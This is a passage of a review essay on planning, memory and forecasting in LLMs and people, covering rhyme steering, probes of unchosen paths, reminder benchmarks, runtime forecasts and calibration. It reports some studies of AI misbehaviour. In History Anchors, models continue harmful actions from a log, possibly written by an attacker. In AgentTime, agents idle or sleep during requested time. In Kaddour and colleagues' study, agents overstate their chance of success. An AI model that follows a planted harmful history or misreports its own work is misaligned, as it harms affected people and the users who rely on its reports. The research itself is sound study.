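Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested a simpler intervention on 23 open-weight LLMs with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with each rhyme, then added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. This usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without the intervention. It was much less effective only in models that already rhymed poorly.

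Maar and colleagues distinguish forward planning, in which a model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it. An intervention that changes the final word does not show backward planning, so they tested for it separately. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. If the middle of the line had been leading up to the rhyme, the model should supply a rhyming word more often than chance, and every model did. Lines written under the intervention led up to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led up to the original one.

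The same method worked on questions with one-word answers. When the researchers steered models from "eye" toward "heart", the models more often wrote "a" instead of "an" before the answer. This is good evidence that LLMs, including small ones, prepare for a word several tokens ahead and that the preparation affects what they write. It is weaker evidence that they compare options. "Rabbit" and "habit" may both have been active because both rhyme and fit the context, and the model may have used the more active one without working out how each line would turn out.

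### How far ahead the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked how much a model's activations before it starts writing reveal about its later decisions. They avoided probes, because a probe may do some of the work itself. Instead, they compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between the codes for the prompt and the codes for each later decision. For two codes A and B, this is

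I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum covers every pair of values. It is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other. If each code is equally often 0 or 1 and the two always match, it is one bit.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained separate small models on two tasks and measured how much information the models' activations held about upcoming tokens. The results depended on the task. In a made-up grammar, where most rules concern neighboring tokens, the activations held the most information about the next token, and about a fifth as much about the token ten places later. The other task was to find a path through a network of numbered points, given a list of the connections, and here the information did not fall steadily with distance. On short paths, with two points between the start and the goal, the activations held more information about the second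 of these points than about the first. This would make sense if the model worked backward from the goal.

These figures do not give a planning depth that can be compared with the depths measured in plies for four-in-a-row. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons within a task and do not treat it as a direct measure of planning. Some of the drop in the grammar task may also come from random sampling. If a model picks tokens partly at random, its later decisions depend on picks it has not yet made and cannot know in advance, however much it plans.

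The path task also tested whether models represent options they do not take. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When a model gave one correct path, its earlier activations held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy on short problems, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. These figures are for models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token. The connections for all three paths were in the prompt, so simple copying does not easily explain the difference. But a model that marked every point that could lead to the goal would favor both correct paths without comparing them.

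### The path not taken

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked more closely at unchosen paths. Each problem, or "world", was a small network of states with arbitrary names. A prompt listed the rules for moving between states and the rewards at the end. The LLM had to answer A or B, each of which began a different path. A program called the oracle traced every path exactly to find the best answer and the states along the way, and a second program checked its work.

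Sion probed Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B after three other LLMs chose too poorly to be worth probing. Gemma chose correctly in all 60 test worlds with two-step paths and in 48 of 60 with four-step paths. The probe read the model's activations at the last token before the answer and had to pick, from six candidates, the second state on the path the model was about to reject.

Sion had first planned to ask for the final state on that path. A check of 300 pilot worlds showed that this state always had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any path. A program could recover even the second state by working backward from the rewards.

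Sion fixed the probe and the criteria for success in advance, then ran the test once on sealed data. The main test used 293 pairs of worlds that differed in the unchosen path but had the same best answer. The probe succeeded on a pair only if it was right in both worlds, which random guessing would achieve about 2.8 percent of the time. It succeeded on 2.0 percent of pairs, while a simple program that used seven features of the prompt's text and the model's answer, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5 percent. The probe failed the test because it had to beat four such comparisons and beat only one.

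The failure revealed little about Gemma, because the probe could not even identify state names that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. The probe had represented each name out of context, so Sion tried a new one that used the model's activations at the point where it read the name. The new probe was right on 68.8 percent of pairs in exploratory tests. But the second step had only two states, one on each path, so a control could identify the chosen one and name the other. This control was right on 81.8 percent.

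Sion then redesigned the worlds so that elimination would not work. The unchosen path now split into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the probe had to identify which led to the reward. Each world was paired with another that swapped the two outcomes but kept the same best answer. In the main version, the rules that differed between the paired worlds came after the relevant state names in the prompt. An LLM's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point, so the activations for those names were identical in both worlds. A probe using only those activations and the model's answer would therefore give the same output for both worlds and be right exactly half the time.

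This time the instrument passed its checks. It identified the first state on the chosen path, out of twelve candidates, 88.6 percent of the time, and the chosen path's continuation 75.6 percent of the time. It identified the unchosen continuation 52.1 percent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing (p = .18). It scored 70.3 percent when the differing rules came before the state names, in which case the model's activations at those names could already reflect the difference.

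Sion sorts the evidence that such experiments can provide into four kinds, and the study reached only two of them.

| What the evidence would show | How to test it | Result in Sion's study |
|---|---|---|
| The signal follows the unchosen path | Change that path and keep the choice the same | Not detected in the main version; detected when the differing rules came first |
| Simpler explanations fail | Compare with programs that use only the text, the choice or the state names | The first probe lost to text and choice; the second lost to elimination |
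| The model works out the path while deciding | Vary how much search a problem needs and track the activations | Not tested |
| The information affects the choice | Alter it and see whether the choice changes | Not tested |

The null result in the main version is exploratory and covers one model, one kind of puzzle and one type of probe. Its 95 percent interval runs from 48.0 to 55.7 percent, which does not rule out a small effect. Sion estimated that a sealed follow-up with 600 families of worlds would have had about a 35 percent chance of detecting a two-point advantage, and did not run it.

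The result is also compatible with what Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found. They studied models trained to find paths and summarized activations across the whole prompt, while Sion took the model's state from a single token. A model could represent an unchosen path while reading the rules and retain little of it by the time it answers.

### Testing whether a model compares its options

Even a perfect probe for the unchosen path would not show that the model compared it with the chosen one. The model might represent both paths as part of understanding the prompt, then choose by a shortcut, such as finding the largest reward and tracing it back to A or B. The model is comparing the paths only if its choice depends on what it represents about each of them.

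An intervention could test this. Suppose path A ends in a reward of 6 and path B in a reward of 4, and the model picks A. Researchers could use Maar and colleagues' method to find how activations differ between worlds where B's reward is 4 and worlds where it is 7, then add that difference before the model answers. If the model compares the rewards, it should switch to B, but it should still pick A after the same change in a world where A's reward is 9. A model that merely favored B whenever B's reward looked high would switch both times. The researchers would also need to show that equally large changes to irrelevant information don't make the model switch.

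This would establish that the model compares the rewards, but it could have found them without following the paths forward. To test whether it follows them, researchers could change the model's representation of an intermediate state on path B to one that leads to a different reward under the rules. If the model is following the path, its representation of the final reward should change to match, and its choice should change when the new reward is high enough. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with a factual question. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California.

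## Memory: telling planning from recall

An agent may book the right flight because it worked out where each option would lead, or because it repeats the answer from a very similar trip. Recall is often the better method, since it is quick and usually right. But an evaluator who wants to know how an agent will handle an unfamiliar trip has to tell the two apart. Research on people offers some ways to do this, but also suggests that imagining the future depends partly on memory.

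### How people build imagined events

In 2007, the psychologists Donna Rose Addis and Daniel Schacter proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, which holds that people imagine events by recombining details of events they remember. A woman who has never seen Lisbon's airport can picture her brother there by combining her memories of his face and of an arrivals hall from another trip.

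If this is right, people who cannot remember events should also have trouble imagining them. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested five people with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, along with ten healthy people. Each person described ten imagined scenes, such as a beach, a museum or a future meeting with a friend. On a 0–60 scale of richness, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1 (p = .002). The patients' scenes also lacked a coherent layout. The patients tended to agree with statements such as "it was a collection of separate images", and they averaged 0.10 on an index of spatial coherence, compared with 3.68 for the healthy people.

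Forgetting the task probably does not explain the deficit. The patients had a reminder in front of them and did not repeat themselves, and one patient did no better when given pictures, sounds and smells. However, another of the five imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reports that he had lost half the volume of his hippocampus, and that the remaining tissue on the right side became more active when he imagined scenes. It also reports that the deficit appeared again in seven other patients.

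Seven of the ten scenes had nothing to do with the future, so the patients had trouble imagining scenes in general. This fits scene construction theory, a rival account that Mullally and Maguire favor. According to this theory, the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting that remembered and imagined events both need. Memory and imagination would then fail together because they share this component, even if imagination does not draw on memories of particular events.

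Brain scans are compatible with both accounts. Addis describes two 2007 studies that scanned healthy people while they remembered past events and imagined future ones. Both activities engaged the default mode network, a set of connected brain regions including the hippocampus and parts of the prefrontal cortex. This overlap does not show that imagining depends on remembering. Addis revised the hypothesis in 2018 and now treats remembering and imagining as two products of one process, which builds events from general knowledge as well as remembered details.

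### Choosing for the future without personal memories

General knowledge seems to matter a great deal for thinking about the future. People with semantic dementia gradually lose their knowledge of facts and concepts. *Neural Substrates of Semantic Prospection* (Irish, Eyre and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which these patients had severe difficulty thinking about the future of the wider world. Such findings led to the semantic scaffolding hypothesis, that general knowledge may be essential for any thinking about the future. In their own study, Irish and colleagues tested 15 people with Alzheimer's disease and 15 with another form of dementia. Both groups had trouble thinking about their personal future and the future of public issues such as politics. Poor episodic memory accounted for the personal difficulties, while the difficulties with public issues reflected both episodic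 memory and general knowledge.

In *What are the essential cognitive requirements for prospection (thinking about the future)?*, Osman (2014) concludes that episodic memory is sufficient for prospection but not necessary. Part of the argument is that people with autism, schizophrenia or depression have trouble thinking about the future, though not all of these groups have impaired episodic memory. But those cases suggest that episodic memory is *not* sufficient. To show that it is unnecessary, researchers would need to find someone who lacks episodic memory and can still deal with the future.

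The patient known as K.C. lost nearly all of his hippocampus in a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he could no longer re-experience or imagine events in his own life, though his intelligence was intact and he kept much of his earlier general knowledge. In *Future decision‐making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012) had him choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. He valued later rewards less, as most people do, and his choices were as consistent as those of healthy people. Yet he could not imagine what he would do with the rewards or explain why he would wait for a larger one. K.C. is a single case, but Kwan, Craver and colleagues report in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice* that people with amnesia do not generally show unusual impatience in such choices.

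People with amnesia can also reason about how events could have gone differently. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) found that patients with hippocampal damage did this about as well as healthy people for complex episodes that did not come from their own lives. So people can do some reasoning about possible events that they cannot picture in rich detail. It is less clear whether they can plan this way. Choosing between two sums of money does not require working out a sequence of steps, and Osman points out that research on prospection has mostly asked people to imagine events and rarely tested planning.

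An LLM resembles K.C. in that it has extensive general knowledge, acquired in training, but its only records of particular past tasks are in its context (the text it is currently processing) or in a separate store it can search. K.C.'s choices suggest that an LLM could still make sensible choices about the future. They also show that sensible choices are weak evidence of simulating the future, because he made them without being able to imagine it. The evidence is even weaker for an LLM, because its training text contains worked answers to many planning problems.

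### When past success and present facts disagree

Simple arithmetic shows how the two-step task separates planning from habit. Suppose the red train in the earlier example of the diverted train goes north 70 percent of the time and south 30 percent, and the blue train does the reverse. The commuter starts by valuing each train and each direction at 0.5, and the café in the south is worth 1.

A model-free commuter gives the credit to the train. If each new experience moves a value halfway toward the latest result, red rises to 0.75, blue stays at 0.5, and the commuter takes red again. A model-based commuter gives the credit to the place, so south rises to 0.75 and north stays at 0.5. The trains are then worth

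red = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

blue = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675,

and the commuter switches to blue. The same arithmetic, with a bad morning worth 0, gives the other predictions.

| What happened on the red train | Model-free choice next day | Model-based choice next day |
|---|---|---|
| Went north as usual, good morning | Red | Red |
| Went north as usual, bad morning | Blue | Blue |
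| Diverted south, good morning | Red | Blue |
| Diverted south, bad morning | Blue | Red |

The two strategies lead to different actions only on the diverted mornings. An evaluator could give an LLM the same task, but psychologists have published so much about it that the LLM may have learned the expected answer in training. A better test would be a new task in which, as in the original, the action that worked before is no longer the best one.

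For example, an agent could book fifty trips on which the evening flight is always the best choice. The evaluator then tells it only that the last bus into town now leaves an hour earlier. That is before the evening flight lands. An agent that repeats what has worked will keep booking the evening flight until a trip goes wrong, while one that works out the consequences will switch on the next trip. The first booking after the change is the most informative, because later ones could reflect feedback.

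The evaluator could instead change the reward, for instance by saying that the traveler now cares more about sleep than price. This is a weaker test than changing the bus timetable, because an agent that has stored where each booking usually leads can look up that outcome and value it differently, without working out anything new. A timetable change makes the stored outcome wrong.

An agent might also switch flights whenever it sees a notice about buses, so the evaluator should include notices about routes the traveler does not need. If the agent fails to switch, the evaluator should ask it when the last bus leaves. An agent that answers correctly remembered the time but did not use it.

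Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Agent Memory*, ran a related experiment at Microsoft. An agent built on GPT-5.4 answered 40 questions about a database whose structure changed without warning after question 20. It passed 39 percent of the questions when it kept nothing between them, and 70 percent when a second agent wrote notes for it. The second agent had no way to check its notes, and some went out of date, including one that kept the name of a field that no longer existed. Letting it check them against the database raised the pass rate to 73 percent, but that difference is well within the margin of error. Since nobody told the first agent about the change, a mistake on question 21 would not show a failure to plan. The experiment is better evidence that memory helps agents than that they plan.

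### Familiar and novel chess positions

Researchers can also make recall less useful by keeping the rules and changing the situation. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked LLMs for the best move in 500 familiar, 500 intermediate and 500 novel positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The intermediate positions came from playing 20 random moves from the start of a game. The novel positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

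A chess engine measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to a maximum of 1,000. Illegal moves also counted as 1,000. Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, lost an average of 14 per move in familiar positions, 207 in intermediate ones and 729 in novel ones. Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning off, lost 35, 434 and 830 respectively.

Novel positions may simply be harder, since a careless move can do more damage on a chaotic board. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2 percent in familiar positions to 51.6 percent in novel ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2 to 72.0 percent. Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers written in invalid notation, which may have little to do with understanding the board. But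 the pattern held when the researchers scored the same moves in a second notation.

Such errors would also cut lookahead short, since simulated moves often lead to unfamiliar positions.

Moving from minimal to moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss per move by 77 percent in familiar positions, to 12 hundredths of a pawn, and by 65 percent in novel ones, to 299. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps LLMs exploit what they remember, because the percentage gain per token was smallest in novel positions. The absolute gains support a different reading, since reasoning saved about 550 hundredths of a pawn per move in novel positions and only about 40 in familiar ones, where GPT-5's loss was already small. In novel positions it still lost about three pawns per move after writing an average of 17,000 tokens.

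The study has no human baseline, and its LLMs date from 2023 to early 2026. It shows that these LLMs depended heavily on familiar positions when they reasoned little, and that reasoning partly made up for this. The unfamiliar board games that Collins and colleagues gave people would be a harder test, because some of those games also reverse the usual rule for winning.

### Remembering to act at the right moment

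To carry out a plan, a person has to remember the intention when its cue appears. Psychologists call this prospective memory. For example, a traveler who means to buy a bus ticket on landing sees the ticket machine and remembers to buy one. Szpunar, Addis and colleagues (2013), in *Memories of the Future*, distinguish this from remembering what one imagined, such as how the arrivals hall would look. They also describe evidence that thinking ahead helps memory. People who had imagined a future camping trip later recalled more of the items they had considered for it than people who had thought back to a past trip.

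*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests something similar in LLMs with 1,265 tasks. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello. In some versions, the user makes another request at the same moment. In others, the problem has already been solved, so the assistant should not bring it up. The table gives the percentage of tasks each LLM handled correctly.

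| LLM | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, with another request | Reminder no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

An assistant that always gave a reminder would score 100, 100 and 0. GPT-5.2 tended toward this pattern, giving needless reminders in 56 percent of the solved cases, compared with 17 percent for GPT-4o. Subtracting these percentages from the scores in the first column leaves 42 points for GPT-5.2 and 46 for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough, because only three of the five types of task have solved versions, but it suggests that GPT-5.2 gave reminders more readily without being better at judging when users needed them. Its advantage over GPT-4o was that another request rarely distracted it.

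Forgetting does not explain most of the failures. As conversations grew to 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o still answered at least 98 percent of direct questions about earlier facts, such as where the cello was. But it went from acting on those facts unprompted in over 90 percent of cases to under 40 percent.

In most of these tasks, however, nobody has formed an intention. The user mentions the cello without asking for a reminder, so the assistant has to notice a risk as well as remember a fact. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions where the user does ask for one, which are closer to what psychologists mean by prospective memory. With the request, GPT-4.1's score on tasks about tracking objects and similar changes rose from 57 to 100 percent. In conversations of 40,000 tokens it rose from 32 to 81 percent, so length still caused some failures even when the intention was explicit.

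Many assistants search a store of past conversations for passages that resemble the user's latest message. This works badly when the message has little in common with the relevant passage, as with "I've arrived" and the cello. *Memory That Looks Forward* (Groff, 2026) adds a list of open commitments, each with a date or a condition. When one comes due, the system multiplies the linked passage's similarity score by 1.3. A passage scoring 0.50 would rise to 0.65 and overtake an unrelated one at 0.60, but a passage at 0.40 would reach only 0.52 and stay behind.

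Groff tested this on 175 artificial tasks. In the 22 hard ones that called for a reminder, ordinary search never put the commitment among its top five results, while the new method did so in 21. In 53 tasks designed to check for it, the new method never promoted a commitment the user had already dealt with. But Groff compiled the list of commitments from the answer key, so the results are an upper limit for a system that has to extract them from conversation. The tasks tested only whether the system found the passage, not whether an assistant would act on it. And only 17 to 29 percent of the naturally worded dialogues were hard for ordinary search.

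### Following a recorded past

An agent's records can also mislead it. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 LLMs 100 scenarios, each with a log of three harmful actions already taken. In one, a student has asked for leaked exam material, paid for it and studied from it. The LLM then chooses among telling the instructor, asking the integrity office for a ruling, quietly continuing to use the material, and sharing answers with friends. Only the first two options count as safe.

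Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action under neutral instructions. When Rodríguez Salgado added one sentence telling the LLM to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, the same four chose unsafe actions in 91 to 98 percent of scenarios. Smaller LLMs from the same companies changed much less. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 0 to 14 percent.

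The sentence had little effect when the log contained no harmful actions. With three safe past actions, no LLM chose an unsafe action more than 8 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 chose one at most 3 percent of the time when the log contained one harmful action, but up to 76 percent of the time when it contained two. These results partly reflect obedience, since the LLMs had an explicit order to continue the strategy and the log showed what that strategy was.

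Evidence that a log can steer an LLM without such an instruction is weaker. Under neutral instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose unsafe actions in 76 percent of scenarios, but this fell to 47 percent when the researcher changed the order of the options. The researcher also did not compare the harmful log with a safe one under neutral instructions, so the harmful log may not have caused the remaining unsafe choices. In each scenario, the LLMs stated one choice, with reasoning turned off where possible, and did not carry it out or see its consequences.

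The LLMs were continuing a log that someone else had written, so although the pattern looks like habit, they had not learned it from their own rewards. In deployed systems, such a log may come from another model or from an attacker. A person can sometimes reject a false account of their past because they remember it differently, but an LLM has nothing to check the log against if the log is its only record of its earlier actions.

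## Forecasting one's own time and success

People can know their own track record and still ignore it when they make a forecast. In a classroom survey, students recalled finishing about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than they had expected, yet students go on expecting to finish the next one on time. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for believing that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late.

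### Predicting when a thesis will be finished

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students completing honors theses when they would submit them. Each student gave a best estimate, plus one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as badly as possible. The 33 who finished while the researchers kept records took 55.5 days on average.

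| Forecast | Average prediction (days) | Students who finished by then (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7 |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7 |

Fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. Students who predicted a later date still tended to finish later (a correlation of .77), so the forecasts were useful for ranking students by finishing time even though most were too early. According to *Backward planning*, later studies have found that people also underestimate how long many personal, academic and work-related tasks will take.

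Buehler and colleagues had 78 other students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. In the 67 usable recordings, 71 percent of the thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 3 percent were about problems that might come up, and 7 percent were about the past, mostly past successes. This fits Gilbert and Wilson's account of imagined futures that leave things out. Students who finished on time had mentioned the past no more often than the others, but such remarks were too rare for this comparison to be a good test.

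### Forecasting from similar tasks

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use. Singular information is about the task itself, such as which chapters remain to be written. Distributional information is about how long similar tasks took. Psychologists call forecasting from distributional information "taking the outside view."

Suppose the traveler to Lisbon expects to be on the bus 40 minutes after landing, because she has pictured the walk, the passport check and the ticket machine. On her last ten trips, the median was 70 minutes. To take the outside view, she would start from 70 and adjust only for a specific reason, such as having no suitcase to collect this time.

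Buehler and colleagues tested whether recalling the past improves forecasts. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how long before a deadline they usually finished such work and was told to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that could happen.

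| What students did first | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction (days) | Finished by predicted time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29.3 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
| Recalled it and linked it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60.0 |

Recall alone did not significantly change the forecasts. Linking the past to the present task removed the optimism on average because forecasts that were too long now balanced those that were too short, but individual forecasts were no more accurate. The third group had also imagined a slower course of events, which may have helped them regardless of what they remembered.

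Students remembered finishing earlier tasks about one day before their deadlines, but they finished this assignment several days early, so a forecast based on memory alone would have been much too pessimistic. The outside view works only if the earlier tasks are similar and the record of them is accurate.

People make the opposite error about other people's tasks, overestimating how long they will take. In the last experiment, observers predicted when students from the first group would finish. Those students had predicted they would take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5 days.

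### Language models often expect to take longer than they do

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four LLMs on 68 tasks, ranging from writing a one-line program to writing a medical report. Each LLM estimated how many seconds a task would take it, then did the task while a program timed it. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The paper makes a general claim that estimates are 4 to 7 times too long, but that range describes the average overestimates of these two models. The other two, the small open-weight models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, more often underestimated, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration.

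An LLM's training data includes a great deal about how long tasks take people, but its prompt doesn't show how fast the model is running. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. GPT-5 overestimated how long its tasks would take by a median factor of 7.8 at minimal reasoning effort and 3.8 at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the drop to the extra reasoning, which made the tasks take longer and brought their durations closer to human ones.

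The LLMs also had to say which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, which Garikaparthi calls counter-intuitive, the task rated as harder finished sooner. GPT-5 was right on 2 of the 11, or 18 percent, which is significantly worse than guessing (p = .033). This suggests that it judged duration by difficulty. But the other three LLMs scored between 45 and 55 percent, and if all four had been guessing, at least one would have scored as low as GPT-5 about 12 percent of the time. In some pairs, the durations were nearly equal, such as 8.3 and 8.4 seconds. The evidence that LLMs overestimate is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they do.

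An evaluator who copied a human test of the planning fallacy could easily miss an LLM's overestimates of its own time. One of Buehler and colleagues' measures was the share of people who finished by the time they had predicted, which was 30 percent for the thesis students. An LLM whose every estimate was six times too long would score 100 percent and appear unbiased. Multiplying the students' best estimates by 1.64 would have removed their average error, but the same correction would raise GPT-5's median overestimate from a factor of 6.1 to a factor of 10.

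A better measure is the ratio of the forecast to the actual time, which shows both underestimates and overestimates. The evaluator also should not assume that an LLM's errors have the same cause as people's. The students apparently underestimated how long they would take because they were thinking about their plans. An LLM that relies on what it has read about other people's work may be more like the observers, who overestimated.

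### Forecasting a runtime and keeping to one

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including science questions, software engineering, office work and AI research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take and did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

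In other sessions, the researchers asked the agents to work on each task for a set time. Each task had three durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Across all tasks, the durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too long (%) | Average overestimate | Typical miss in either direction | Runs within 5% of the requested time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
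| Fable 5.1 | 63 | 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 3 times | 3.8 times | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66 | 1.4 times | 2.9 times | 63 |

These forecasts also err in the opposite direction to the planning fallacy, but the average bias is small for Fable and Astra. The main problem with their forecasts is imprecision, as it was for the students who related their past experience to the present task. The tasks differ too much from Garikaparthi's for a comparison of the two studies to show how much LLMs improved between them.

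Astra kept to a requested time far better than it forecast how long it would take. Its runs typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, while its forecasts missed by a factor of 2.9. An agent can keep to a requested time without foresight by checking a clock and stopping when the time is up. It also doesn't have to work the whole time. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish early and then explicitly slept in 14, and it rechecked earlier work in 74. On nearly two-thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, it worked 1.9 times longer.

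In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, more information about a task did not make either of two agents consistently more accurate at forecasting. The agents, Sol and an earlier Anthropic model, could read a program's documentation or explore the program with tools before forecasting how long it would take to rebuild. With the extra information, Sol's forecasts just grew longer. All of it was singular information, the kind the thesis students already had.

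Time information helped agents much more when they estimated how long they had worked on a finished task. With an elapsed-time tool, their estimates were almost exact. Without the tool, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when its session still contained timestamps and other clues, and by a factor of 5.38 when the researchers removed those clues.

That leaves open whether knowing past runtimes improves the next forecast. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on the five tasks before the feedback to 2.3 times on the five after. But the tasks were different, so the second set may just have been easier to forecast. Garikaparthi recommends logging how long each type of task takes and looking the figure up. In *Learning to Wait* (2025), an agent gets a similar aid, a summary of the previous round's timing,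 as it learns to wait for three simulated computing jobs that average 35, 45 and 55 seconds. Each job's duration varies by roughly a fifth around its average, so even an agent with a perfect record of past durations would often be several seconds off.

A stronger test would have agents forecast the same tasks using either a log of similar tasks or a log of unrelated ones. If both logs improved the forecasts equally, the agents had probably just learned to give shorter estimates. If the log of similar tasks helped more, they were using the outside view. Both logs would have to come from the same model and hardware, since a change in either could make old runtimes useless.

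### Calibration and discrimination

Before an agent starts a task, knowing whether it will succeed is often more important than knowing how long it will take. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on Gemini 3 Pro solved 22 percent of a set of programming tasks. When the same LLM reviewed the finished work, its estimates of success averaged 77 percent.

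The Brier score measures how far such forecasts are from what happened. For each task, it takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the task succeeded or 0 if it failed, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares across all tasks, and lower is better. The same rule can score forecasts of any yes-or-no event, such as whether an action will cause harm.

Suppose 22 of 100 tasks succeed. A forecaster who says 0.77 every time scores

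0.22 × (0.77 − 1)² + 0.78 × (0.77 − 0)² = 0.012 + 0.462 ≈ 0.47,

and one who says 0.22 every time scores

0.22 × (0.22 − 1)² + 0.78 × (0.22 − 0)² = 0.134 + 0.038 ≈ 0.17.

The second forecaster is calibrated, because 22 percent of the tasks given a 22 percent chance succeed. But its forecasts don't help anyone decide which tasks to hand to the agent, since every task gets the same number.

Telling likely successes from likely failures is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Forecasts can be good in one respect and bad in the other, as four imaginary forecasters of the same 100 tasks show.

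| Forecasts | Brier score | AUROC | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 for every task | 0.47 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.22 for every task | 0.17 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.99 for each success, 0.90 for each failure | 0.63 | 1.00 | No |
| 0.40 for 50 tasks, of which 20 succeed; 0.04 for the rest, of which 2 succeed | 0.14 | 0.76 | Yes |

The third forecaster has the worst Brier score but separates successes from failures perfectly. Someone who noticed the pattern could attempt only the tasks rated 0.99 and never fail. The fourth is the most useful to someone who takes the probabilities at face value, because attempting only the tasks rated 0.40 would halve the work and keep 20 of the 22 successes.

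### Forecasts before the work and reviews after it

Kaddour and colleagues tested agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. One agent attempted each task, and other agents built on the same LLM estimated its chance of success. One made its estimate before the attempt, when it could read the existing code but not run it. Another made its estimate after reviewing the finished change.

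| LLM | Tasks solved (%) | Average forecast before (%) | Average estimate after (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Every average was far too high. For all three LLMs, the forecasts made beforehand distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the reviews did, even though the reviewers had more information. None of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant, and the three LLMs attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that a finished change looks plausible. On one task where the change failed, the agent that made its forecast beforehand gave a 45 percent chance of success, noting that the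 solution depended on a setting it could not look up, while the agent that reviewed the finished change gave 82 percent.

Gemini's reviews had a Brier score of 0.65, worse than the 0.47 it would have scored by answering 77 percent every time. Its estimates varied from task to task, but the variation was almost unrelated to which changes worked, so it only added error.

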